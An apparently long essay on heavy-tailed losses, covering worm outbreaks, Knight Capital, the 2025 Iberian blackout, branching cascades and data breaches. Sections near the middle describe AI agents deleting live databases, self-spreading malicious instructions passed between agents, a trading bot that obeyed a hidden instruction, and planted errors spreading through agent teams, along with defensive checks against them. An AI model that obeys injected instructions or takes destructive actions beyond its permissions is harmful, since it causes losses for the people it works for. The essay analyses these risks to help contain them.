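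|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.36 | 1 in 12 | infinite |
| 4 hours | 0.72 | 1 in 146 | infinite |
| 2 hours | 1.44 | 1 in 21,000 | 3.3 times the start |
| 1 hour | 2.89 | 1 in 450 million | 1.5 times the start |

Halving either the time to a stop or the growth rate doubles a, which squares the chance of any given large loss. The mean loss is finite only when s is greater than g, that is, when the average response takes less than 1.44 doubling times, which is just under three hours here.

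Cleaning individual machines is different from stopping the whole outbreak. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), a study of the worm Conficker, estimates that an infected machine took 156 minutes on average to recover. Recoveries like these slow the outbreak but do not end it. In Reed and Hughes's version with births and deaths, if each machine infects others at rate λ and recovers at rate δ, the exponent is s/(λ − δ). Cleaning machines as fast as they infect others brings the growth to zero, and the power law disappears.

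Real growth is uneven. Chernikova and colleagues ran 15 WannaCry attacks on test machines and found that an infected machine often went quiet for a while before trying again to spread. Pauses lower the average growth rate but leave the early growth exponential. Reed and Hughes also let the growth rate fluctuate at random and still get a power law. In the example above, if fluctuations add 0.25 to the variance of the loss's logarithm every hour while the expected loss still doubles every two hours, an exponent of 0.72 becomes 0.78 and one of 1.44 becomes 1.30. Both exponents move towards 1 without crossing it, so the condition for a finite mean stays the same.

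The more doubtful assumption is the constant stopping rate. WannaCry's end fits it quite well. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers routinely register the domains that malware contacts, so someone was bound to register this one, and Hutchins was the first to do so. The assumption can also be weaker than step 2 suggests. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020), which applies the same argument to case counts in American counties, shows that only the long durations need to become exponentially rarer. If every outbreak had to end within a day, the power law would end at the largest loss possible in a day.

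The evidence that worms follow this formula is indirect. Reed and Hughes show nearly straight logarithmic plots for American towns, surnames and web files, but Clauset and colleagues found this kind of evidence unreliable. Testing the formula for worms would require the sizes of many outbreaks, including small ones stopped after reaching, say, ten machines, and nobody seems to have collected this data.

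### Growth for a fixed time and growth with setbacks

Economists call growth by random percentages Gibrat growth. If every loss grows this way for the same length of time, loss sizes follow a lognormal distribution instead of a power law. For example, if the median loss doubles every two hours, with the same fluctuations as before, and every loss runs for exactly four hours, the typical loss ends at four times its starting size. Only about 1 in 59 million exceeds 1,000 times its starting size, compared with 1 in 146 when growth was steady and losses stopped at random after four hours on average. Nearly all of the danger comes from the few losses that run much longer than usual.

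The Kesten process, named after the mathematician Harry Kesten, has no final stop at all. It describes a quantity that usually shrinks and occasionally multiplies, and that a small inflow keeps from vanishing. At each step the current size X becomes A · X + B, where A is a random multiplier and B is the inflow. An infection that a company keeps clearing, but that keeps returning from machines it has forgotten to update, would behave roughly like this. If the size shrinks on average (in logarithms), the tail exponent is the positive number a that solves

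E[A^a] = 1

where E denotes the average over the possible values of A. Suppose A is 2 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3. With a = 1, the average is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the tail exponent is 1. One can check this by counting doublings. Halvings are twice as common as doublings, and in such a random walk the chance of ever getting one doubling above the present level is 1/2. The chance of getting ten above it is 1 in 1,024, so growth by a factor of about 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, as the exponent implies.

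Lowering the chance of a doubling from 1/3 to 1/4 raises a to 1.58, but reducing the inflow B does not change a. In the continuous version that Kumamoto and Kamihigashi derive, the inflow affects only the lower part of the distribution. For the infected company, blocking most reinfections would therefore make the usual outbreak smaller but would not change the relative frequency of very large ones, unless the infection died out altogether.

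### Knight Capital and losses that are only fast

The case of Knight Capital shows that speed alone does not produce a power law. On 1 August 2012, this American stock-trading firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it did not record that they had already been filled. It sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212.

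The SEC order gives totals, not losses by minute, so steady growth has to be inferred from the fact that one faulty stock order did not cause others. Knight's staff made the losses worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too, but this could raise the rate of loss at most eightfold, and only once. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average.

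If a loss grows by a fixed amount r per minute and the stopping rate is s per minute, the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−sx/r). This is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Doubling r doubles every loss but doesn't make losses many times the mean any more common.

Knight's loss may have accelerated somewhat, because its position was growing while its own orders pushed prices against it. In the simplest case, the loss would grow with the square of time. The table compares this with steady and exponential growth, assuming that each has a constant chance of being stopped per unit of time. The exponential row uses a = 1.44.

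| How the loss grows | Chance of exceeding 10 times the mean | Chance of exceeding 100 times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| At a steady rate | 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 10^43 |
| With the square of time | 1 in 87 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Exponentially | 1 in 152 | 1 in 4,200 |

When losses grow with the square of time, more of them reach ten times the mean than when they grow exponentially, but far fewer reach a hundred times the mean. An analyst whose record contains only moderately large losses could therefore misjudge which process produced them.

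Losses across many trading firms could still follow a power law if the rates at which the firms can lose money followed one. The heavy tail would then come from the sizes of the firms, not from the fault.

### When size attracts attention

One objection to a constant stopping rate is that people notice large losses sooner. Hutchins went looking for WannaCry because a forum for sharing information about threats was full of reports from hospitals all over Britain. He wrote on his blog, MalwareTech, that ransomware on a single public-sector system would hardly have been news, but so many systems failing at once stood out. Maersk took its network offline for a similar reason, when whole parts of the business went down together.

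If the stopping rate at size x is s(x), the tail exponent near that size is s(x)/g, so a stopping rate that rises with size makes the tail steeper as losses grow. In the earlier example, the loss doubles every two hours and the mean time to a stop is four hours. If the stopping rate starts at 0.25 per hour, as before, and rises by that amount with each tenfold increase in size, the chance of a thousandfold loss drops from 1 in 146 to about 1 in 257,000, and the tail bends downwards like a lognormal's.

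If attention speeds up the response only to a limited degree, the tail is still a power law for larger losses. Suppose the mean time to a stop falls from four hours to two once the loss reaches 100 times its starting size, and stays at two. The exponent is 0.72 below that point and 1.44 above it. The chance of a thousandfold loss is now 1 in 768, still much higher than the 1 in 21,000 that a two-hour response from the outset would have given, because the loss had already grown a hundredfold before the response sped up.

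Noticing a loss also helps only if people can act in time. At Maersk the infection took seven minutes and the shutdown took at least six hours. Unplugging the machines could protect the few that had survived, but it could hardly have changed how many the worm reached. If the shutdown had come at a random time, averaging six hours after the infection began, it would have had about a 2% chance of coming before the worm finished. These figures imply an a of about 0.002, at which nearly every outbreak grows until it reaches its cutoff. The distribution of losses then depends on how large the connected networks are.

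A large loss can even be harder to stop than a small one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NotPetya knocked out Maersk's internet telephones and that the index to the company's backups was on an infected server. During the WannaCry outbreak, unknown attackers flooded the servers behind the domain with traffic. Kryptos Logic warns that the worm could have started spreading again if the servers had gone offline. When damage weakens the response like this, s falls as the loss grows, and the tail gets heavier.

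For the largest cyber losses, the objection is therefore right about outbreaks that last hours or days, but mostly wrong about those that last minutes. Automation can make it hold for fast outbreaks too. Maersk later installed software that disconnects any device behaving suspiciously, without waiting for a person to decide. When a related worm, Bad Rabbit, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it spread no further, according to Computer Weekly. Companies can also limit what a worm can reach. Banks guesses that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines if no one at Maersk had held permanent administrator rights.

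### AI failures that copy themselves

Most of the damaging AI agent failures reported so far happened quickly, but the losses did not compound. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites coding agents that in 2025 and 2026 deleted live databases, wiped home directories or destroyed important business data, each with a single command. Such a loss happens all at once, and its size depends on what the agent had permission to change. The table sorts several kinds of AI failure by how the loss grows.

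| AI failure | How the loss grows | Tail if the stopping rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database | In one step | Set by the value of what agents can reach |
| A trading agent repeats a bad order | At a steady rate | Thin |
| A popular chatbot gives the same bad advice | With the number of conversations | Thin, unless use itself is growing exponentially |
| An agent launches copies that launch more copies | Exponentially | Power law, up to a spending or computing limit |
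| A malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent | Exponentially | Power law, up to the number of agents that would obey it |
| An attacker uses AI to build a conventional worm | Exponentially | Power law, up to the number of vulnerable machines |

The chatbot can still do enormous harm because its audience is so large, but losses with a very high mean and a thin tail are a different problem from losses that follow a power law. Errors passed between cooperating agents can also multiply, though there the number of further errors each one causes matters more than how fast they spread.

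The closest AI equivalent of WannaCry is an instruction that spreads itself between agents. An agent reads a message, treats part of it as a command and passes the command on to other agents. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a controlled setting with email assistants built on language models. No major loss from such a worm seems to have become public by early December 2026. The trading bot that obeyed a hidden instruction lost $200,000, but that was a single theft that did not spread to other agents.

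The same two rates would determine how heavy the tail is. If each compromised agent sends the instruction to 20 others an hour and 2% of them obey, g is about 0.4 per hour. If it also takes four hours on average to stop an outbreak, a is 0.63 and about 1 outbreak in 75 grows a thousandfold. If better training cut the share that obey to 1%, a would be 1.25 and only about 1 outbreak in 5,600 would grow that much. A defence that still fails once in a hundred messages could therefore be well worth having, even though it would look poor in a test of single attacks.

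AI could also make conventional worms worse. WannaCry exploited a flaw that already had a fix. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic's Mythos models can discover unknown flaws, and many more machines would be vulnerable to a worm that exploited one of these. For a worm that scans at random, the early growth rate is proportional to the share of addresses that are vulnerable. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines would therefore double g, halve a and double the cutoff. The same arithmetic applies to agents that share a model if an instruction that fools one fools the rest.

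Sharing a model has an advantage too, because the company that runs it can block a malicious instruction for all its customers at once, much as registering one domain halted WannaCry everywhere. Attackers can then reword the instruction. New versions of WannaCry with different domains appeared about a day after the first, and Kryptos Logic says researchers registered those domains before the new versions spread far. A provider that responded as quickly could keep s high, but it could not block instructions to agents running on models that people have downloaded to their own machines.

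None of this gives a value for a. Estimating it would require measuring how often working agents obey instructions from one another and how long providers take to notice and block a bad one. Nobody seems to have published either measurement for agents in everyday use. People may have time to intervene if agents check their messages every few hours. But if agents answer within seconds, an outbreak would spread more like NotPetya did at Maersk, and only an automatic response would be fast enough.

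## Blackouts and failures that spread through a network

The size of a worm outbreak depends on how fast it grows and how soon someone stops it. Other losses also spread from one component to the next, but they end on their own when the latest failures happen to cause no more. The key number in these cascades is the branching ratio m, the average number of further failures that one failure causes. Electricity grids have some of the best records of such losses. Teams of AI agents can pass on errors in a similar way, and three experiments published in 2026 measured parts of that process.

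### The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls the event the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first to begin with voltage that was too high.

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage rises too far. Many generators also hold the voltage down while they run, by absorbing reactive power (power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy). When one disconnects, the voltage can rise for its neighbours, which may then disconnect too. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes this sequence.

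1. The voltage began to vary noticeably from about 10:30. Operators later damped a series of oscillations in the grid, but this reduced the load on the transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.
2. Staff had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.
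3. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnected in Granada.
4. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW across five provinces.
5. At 12:33:19, the two countries fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The blackout cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The losses in steps 3 and 4 came to only 6% of that. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

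Each of the three losses of generation was larger than the one before, which is consistent with m being above 1, but three losses are too few to estimate m. A grid can normally survive the loss of 355 MW, but that day many generators were already close to disconnecting. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants controlled voltage less than the rules required. The value of m therefore depends on both the grid's design and its state at the time.

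The main automatic safeguard also failed. Both countries' systems disconnected some customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not correct excess voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines still further. The disconnection from France did more to limit the damage, since the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The cascade stopped only because it had reached everything still connected.

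### Counting the failures that each failure causes

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of m, regardless of what has happened so far. One initial failure causes m failures on average, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is

1 + m + m² + ... = 1/(1 − m)

The chance of a very long chain depends on how much the number of further failures varies. If each failure has many small chances of causing another, this number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that a cascade has exactly n failures in total is then

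P(N = n) = e^(−mn) · (mn)^(n − 1) / n!

For large n, a standard approximation for n! (Stirling's formula) turns this into

P(N = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) · e^(−n(m − 1 − ln m)) / (m√(2π))

The first factor is a power law with a density exponent of 3/2, so a = 1/2. The second is an exponential cutoff at about 1/(m − 1 − ln m) failures. When m = 1, the second factor equals 1 for every n, so the power law continues without limit.

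| m | Mean number of failures | Cutoff | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 57 billion | negligible |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 13 | 1 in 40 |

Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the mean ten times larger and the cutoff about a hundred times larger, but it hardly changes the small cascades. The share that end with the first failure falls only from 41% to 37%. An operator who had seen only a few dozen short cascades could not tell the two systems apart, although cascades of at least 1,000 failures are more than a thousand times as common when m is 0.99.

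If m is above 1, some cascades keep growing until they run out of components. At m = 1.5, 58% of cascades do this, and the other 42% die out, usually after a few failures. The largest losses then depend on how much is connected, as they did at Maersk and in Spain and Portugal.

### What outage records show

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects earlier fits for several grids. The values of *a* in the table are the paper's density exponents minus one.

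| Grid | Measure of size | a |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy not supplied | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| North America | Power lost | 1.0 |
| Europe | Energy not supplied | 0.7 |
| Europe | Power lost | 1.1 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 0.8 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 0.6 |
| Norway | Power lost | 0.7 |

These are heavy tails, but most are not as heavy as the a = 1/2 of a branching process at m = 1. One reason may be that megawatts are not a count of failures, since a single failure can cut off a village or a city. Another may be that m varies. Suppose m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 when the first failure happens. A chain of n failures is then only likely if m is within about 1/√n of 1, and the chance of that is itself about 1/√n. This raises a from 1/2 to 1, which matches the North American figure for power lost.

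There is some evidence that m varies in this way. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) examined 1,193 American outages between 2002 and 2016 and found that the exponent depended on how much load the grid was carrying. The exponent also differed between day and night in each of the three regions with the most events. (Some researchers think that grids tend to drift towards m = 1, an idea that belongs with self-organized criticality.)

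But the blackout records do not prove that branching causes the power law. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When a cascade splits the grid into islands, the blackout is about as large as the largest city in the affected island. The paper supports this with simulations of the German grid. It also reports that fitting all blackouts gives an exponent a below 1, while methods that focus on the largest ones give a finite mean. If the paper is right, several values of a in the table are too low.

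The power law itself is also in some doubt. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution for blackouts. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) tested seven years of European disturbances and found moderate support for a power law in energy not supplied and power lost, but not in restoration time. Even where the power law held, it covered only what the paper calls a negligible number of events. For energy and power, the paper could rule out a power law with a cutoff, so this record gives no estimate of where the tail must end. A blackout cannot cut off more than the total demand on the connected grid, and the 2025 blackout reached that limit in both countries.

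The uncertainty matters for planning. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* uses North American data with a = 1 and concludes that large blackouts account for much more of the total risk than small ones. But when a is exactly 1, each tenfold range of blackout sizes contributes equally to the total power lost. Large blackouts then dominate the risk only if their costs rise faster than the megawatts lost, which is plausible when hospitals, telephones and water pumps all fail together.

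Studying the failures themselves is a more direct test. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2015) uses data that utilities already keep to study how line outages spread. (This is not the Newman who surveyed power laws.) AI companies do not seem to publish comparable data, such as a log that links each agent's error to the earlier error that caused it.

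### When more links help and when they hurt

A simple branching process leaves out the pattern of connections, which the sociologist Duncan Watts included in a model he published in 2002. In his model, a component fails once a threshold share of its neighbours has failed. Extra links give failures more paths to follow, but they also make each neighbour less important. For example, when a power line with many alternatives fails, each alternative takes only a small part of its load, but any of them could fail next.

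If the threshold is one fifth, a single failed neighbour is enough to bring down a component with five or fewer neighbours, but not one with six or more. In a large network with random links, m early in a cascade depends on the average number of links per component.

| Average links per component | m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Adding links makes a network more dangerous when it is sparse and safer when it is dense. The safe networks at the two extremes have different worst cases. In a sparse network, cascades stop because they run out of connections, and near m = 1 their sizes follow a power law. In a dense network close to the limit, almost no failure spreads, but one that does can surround the remaining components and bring down nearly the whole network, so many years of tiny failures would give little warning of a collapse.

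AI services could show both effects too. Companies that can switch between providers are safer when one goes down, but if they all switch at once, they could overload another provider.

### How activity spreads in teams of AI agents

Agents that work in a team build on each other's output, so one step can trigger many more. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded more than 1.5 million such interactions in about 98,000 runs. Teams of 8 to 512 agents worked for 20 steps on coding, planning, reasoning or question answering. In the main experiment, every agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also varied which agents could communicate, from a simple chain to networks with many connections.

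They traced each intermediate result back to the original result it came from, then counted the steps that followed from that original. In each step, an agent could hand out a subtask, or revise, contradict or merge earlier results. For every type of step, a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted the counts better than a lognormal or a pure power law. The density exponents ranged from 2.16 to 2.71, so a was between 1.16 and 1.71. For the total number of steps that followed one result, a was 1.22.

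This power law covers a short range. For total steps, it starts at 8 and the cutoff is 57, about seven times larger, whereas Roman and Bertolotti ask for a factor of at least 100. The fit also fails in the far tail. The largest cascade had 1,320 steps, and the fitted curve gives a chance of less than one in 100 million that any of the 123,400 cascades in the tail would be that large. This may be because the data pool teams of very different sizes. The average largest cascade grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, which makes it about 34 times larger with 512 agents than with 8.

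More importantly, the experiment measured coordination, not harm. A cascade of 500 steps might be a team solving a hard problem. Still, the most active runs failed their task more often, at 68% compared with about 52% of all runs. In the largest cascades, agents opened new lines of work much faster than they combined the results. Making the agents merge their work whenever this imbalance grew too large raised task success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the network.

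Venkatesh and Cui argue that such teams operate near m = 1, but they did not measure m. Their exponents do not establish that m is near 1, because a simple branching process at m = 1 would give a = 1/2. The comparisons between teams are more informative. When agents handed out subtasks in planning problems, a was 1.24 in a chain and 0.94 in a mesh, a network with many direct links between agents. Stronger models had heavier tails. For total steps, a was 1.74 with a cutoff of 9 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest model they tried, and 1.22 with a cutoff of 57 for GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so current teams may well produce larger cascades.

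### Why some errors take over and others fade

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how a single error spreads through teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents went on to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even though some teams included a reviewer. In mesh networks this took no more than three steps.

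In teams where one manager exchanges messages with all the workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in another. Correcting an error at step 2 left one round of work based on it, while waiting until step 6 left about four.

In other teams, errors shrink as models pass work along. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes, with each model seeing all the earlier answers. They split every answer into separate claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for how poorly the evidence supported it. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last. At a typical handoff, the next model corrected 35% of claims, weakened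 19%, left 21% as they were, made 7% worse and dropped 11%. Some of the lost material was true, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, and Llama 3 may make fewer unsupported claims. When the researchers varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 going first and 0.33 going last, so reading other models' answers seems to have cut its score by about a fifth. The main runs had suggested a cut of more than a third.

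The two experiments used different kinds of error. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it can't do that with a claim that a company has moved its data. Xie and colleagues also placed their error in the agent's own instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they put a bare false claim into ordinary messages instead, it rarely affected the final result in most settings.

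The value of m also depends on how many agents read each answer. In the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, between 29% and 48% of claims passed a handoff without being corrected or dropped, depending on whether weakened claims are included. If these rates hold for false claims and each answer goes to one further agent, m is between 0.3 and 0.5. If each answer goes to three, m is between 0.9 and 1.4, so errors that would fade in a chain of these agents could spread.

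Xie and colleagues give a condition for an error to spread:

β · ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one message, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how quickly the network of links can multiply an error. If every agent reads every other, ρ(A) is one less than the number of agents. The equivalent of m is β · ρ(A)/δ. For mesh teams the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so m would be about 59 in a team of five where every agent reads every other, which makes full adoption unsurprising.

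In this model a single message can persuade an agent, and further messages add to the chance. Extra links therefore never make the team safer, although they can in Watts's model. They would help only if agents waited until several independent sources agreed. The condition can also fail to predict full adoption in a strictly one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no lasting growth. At least one of the two chain frameworks reached full adoption. An error can reach everyone in a short chain without multiplying, provided that no agent drops it.

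### From one team to an economy

Even if every agent in a small team accepts an error, that is weak evidence of how far the error would spread outside the team. A team of six can lose at most six agents' work, however large m is within it. The largest losses depend on m between teams, which is the average number of other teams that accept an error from one team's output.

Suppose each team of six sends its results to 20 other teams, and 3% of those teams accept an error in the results. Between teams, m is then 20 · 0.03 = 0.6, and the average error reaches 2.5 teams, or 15 agents. If 4.5% accept it, m is 0.9 and the average error reaches 10 teams, or 60 agents. The number of agents is six times the number of teams because every agent in an affected team adopts the error. This does not change m between teams, which determines the shape of the tail.

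Nobody seems to have measured m between organisations. It is probably well below 1 today for most kinds of error, because people still read much of what passes between companies, and many systems accept only data in a fixed format. It would rise if agents began to buy from, instruct and report to each other directly. The result for teams with a manager suggests that where an error starts would matter here too. An error in a small firm's system might reach almost no other firms, while the same error in a widely used source of prices or medical advice could reach thousands at once.

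Other failures involve many agents without being cascades. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways a team of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of it. Two of these fit a branching process well: unreliable output that passes from agent to agent, and conformity, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

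Some of the others need a different model. Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input without exchanging messages, so the loss could be huge even if m were zero. Agents with separate goals can each act sensibly and still produce a bad result for the group, and there may then be no first error to trace. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers' risk modellers build catastrophe scenarios for such emergent failures, alongside scenarios in which a shared supplier fails.

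### How checks, limits and human review change m

A check that stops a share c of the errors passing through it multiplies m by 1 − c. To bring m below 1, c must be greater than 1 − 1/m. The check must therefore stop more than half of the errors if m is 2, more than 90% if m is 10, and more than 98% in the mesh team of five, where m is 59.

Xie and colleagues tested a check of this kind against several sorts of planted message. Their software splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks any that conflict and sends them back to be rewritten. The final result was free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict the settings were, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own work.

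Blocking errors was essential, because in a separate comparison where the software checked for errors but could not block them, only 3% of runs ended clean, about the same as with no defence. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) for each usable clean result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. Verifying doubtful claims only when they came from the most influential agents used about 31,000 tokens and worked almost as well, with 93% of runs clean.

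The same arithmetic applies to human review. Suppose m between teams is 2, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. If they check 60% of outputs, m falls to 1.04, and some cascades would still grow without limit. If they check 70%, m falls to 0.88, and the average cascade involves about eight teams. If staff cuts modestly reduced checking, or reviewers grew used to approving good work and caught fewer errors, the worst case could therefore change far more than the typical one. Review would limit cascades most at the few points that many other teams depend on.

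Using several checks helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, 4% get past both, and an m of 10 falls to 0.4. If both are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, 20% get through and m falls only to 2, the same as with one reviewer, so the second adds cost but almost no safety.

Limits on spending, running time or the number of agents don't change m while a cascade is running, but they put a cutoff on its size. At m = 1 the mean cascade size is infinite without a cutoff. If something halts every cascade at 100 failures, the mean is about 15, and if the cutoff is 10,000, it is about 160. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoffs in their own data to limits of this kind, such as how much text an agent can take in. Companies have commercial reasons to relax these limits as agents improve, and doing so allows larger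 cascades even if the agents make no more errors than before.

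## Data breaches, shared suppliers and preferential attachment

A loss can be large without spreading. In 2005, hackers broke into the payment processor CardSystems and put 40 million cardholders at risk in a single attack. The loss was large because one company held so many people's details, and neither a growth rate nor a branching ratio explains its size. Data breaches are the best-documented losses of this kind, and the same reasoning applies when many customers depend on one supplier, as most users of AI do.

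### How breaches inherit their tail

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 data breaches, mainly American, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured each breach by the number of personal records exposed, such as card numbers or medical files. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with a = 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than three orders of magnitude. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, exposed over 90 million records. They tested the power law against a stretched exponential and did not reject it, but they did not test it against a lognormal, which is harder to exclude.

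The exponent was about the same before and after July 2006, when the number of reported breaches stopped rising, and it did not differ detectably between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations. Because the exponent a is below 1, the total number of records lost grows faster than the number of breaches. Doubling the period observed multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches become neither more frequent nor more severe.

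Their explanation starts with the organisations that hold the records.

1. Organisation sizes already follow a power law. The share of organisations with more than S employees falls roughly as 1/S, a pattern known as Zipf's law.
2. The worst breaches grow with the organisation, roughly as S^1.3. Maillart and Sornette estimated this from 269 universities and 105 listed companies. An organisation with ten times as many employees can lose about 20 times as many records.
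3. A breach of more than V records can therefore happen only at an organisation above a certain size, which grows as V^(1/1.3). By step 1, the share of organisations that large falls as V^(−1/1.3), or V^(−0.77).
4. If a thief who gets in is about as likely to take a large haul as a small one, nothing else makes large breaches rarer. The tail exponent is then 0.77, which agrees with the measured 0.7 within its error.

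More generally, suppose organisation sizes have exponent μ, the largest possible loss at an organisation of size S grows as S^σ, and losses at any one organisation have exponent b up to that limit. Then a = b + μ/σ. The paper prints a slightly different formula, but the two agree when μ = 1. With μ = 1 and σ = 1.3, the observed exponent implies that b is close to zero. Maillart and Sornette conclude that organisations need better internal barriers, like the watertight compartments of a ship, so that one break-in does not expose everything.

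The weak point is the assumption that breaches strike large and small organisations equally often. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites earlier work showing that larger organisations face more attacks. The assumption that b = 0 also fits badly with the 2008 paper, in which Maillart and Sornette sorted breaches by the size of the organisation and found that each group followed much the same power law up to its own ceiling. That suggests b is nearer 0.7, and the formula then gives a = 1.47, which makes the tail much too thin. To bring a back to 0.7, breaches would have to strike organisations roughly in proportion to their size, which cancels the formula's second term.

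Both accounts reproduce the exponent. The first attributes it to the sizes of organisations, and the second to variation in the amounts of data that can be taken from within each organisation, whose size sets only the maximum. Those amounts may depend on how unequal the organisation's databases are, since Wheatley and colleagues also cite evidence that the worst breaches scale with its largest sub-unit.

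There is good evidence that large breaches require large stores of data. Wheatley and colleagues studied 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. Large web companies suffered about 4% of the breaches but lost about 70% of the records. Their median breach exposed 6 million records, compared with 60,000 at other non-financial businesses.

### Whether the tail is getting heavier

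For hacks alone, Wheatley and colleagues found that the exponent a fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. At 0.35, a breach ten times larger is only 2.2 times rarer. Lost laptops and accidental disclosures showed no such trend. For all breaches together, an earlier study by Wheatley's group found that the tail had grown heavier, but Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued in 2016 that it had not. Mixing hacks with other breaches could hide a trend that affects only the hacks.

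The shape of the curve is also in dispute. For hacks since 2014, a pure power law fitted significantly worse than one capped at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack so far. A lognormal fitted as well as the capped power law. On logarithmic axes, both curves bend downwards for the largest breaches, so extending a straight line from the smaller ones would exaggerate the chance of the very largest.

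The mean breach size depends heavily on the ceiling. To forecast losses in the last six months of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues assumed a = 0.35, a minimum of 10,000 records and a ceiling of 10 billion. Under those assumptions the median breach exposes about 70,000 records and the mean is about 43 million. Raising the ceiling to 100 billion hardly changes the median but lifts the mean to about 190 million. Their median forecast for the six months was 0.5 billion hacked records, which was close to the outcome, and they gave a 5% chance of more than 7 billion.

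The cost of a breach can have a different exponent from the number of records. If the exponent for records is a, and cost grows as the number of records to the power k, the exponent for cost is a/k. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of k = 0.76, for breaches of moderate size, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. With a = 0.7, the first estimate gives an exponent for cost of 0.92, so the mean cost is infinite, while the second gives 2.3, so the mean is finite.

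Direct evidence on financial losses is mixed. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events, of which only 3,792 had the information they needed. In most types of event and most industries, their estimates of a were low enough to imply an infinite mean. But these estimates cover many thresholds, and a low threshold can make a tail look heavier than it is. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no distinct pattern linking money lost to records affected in the same database, which casts doubt on any single value of k.

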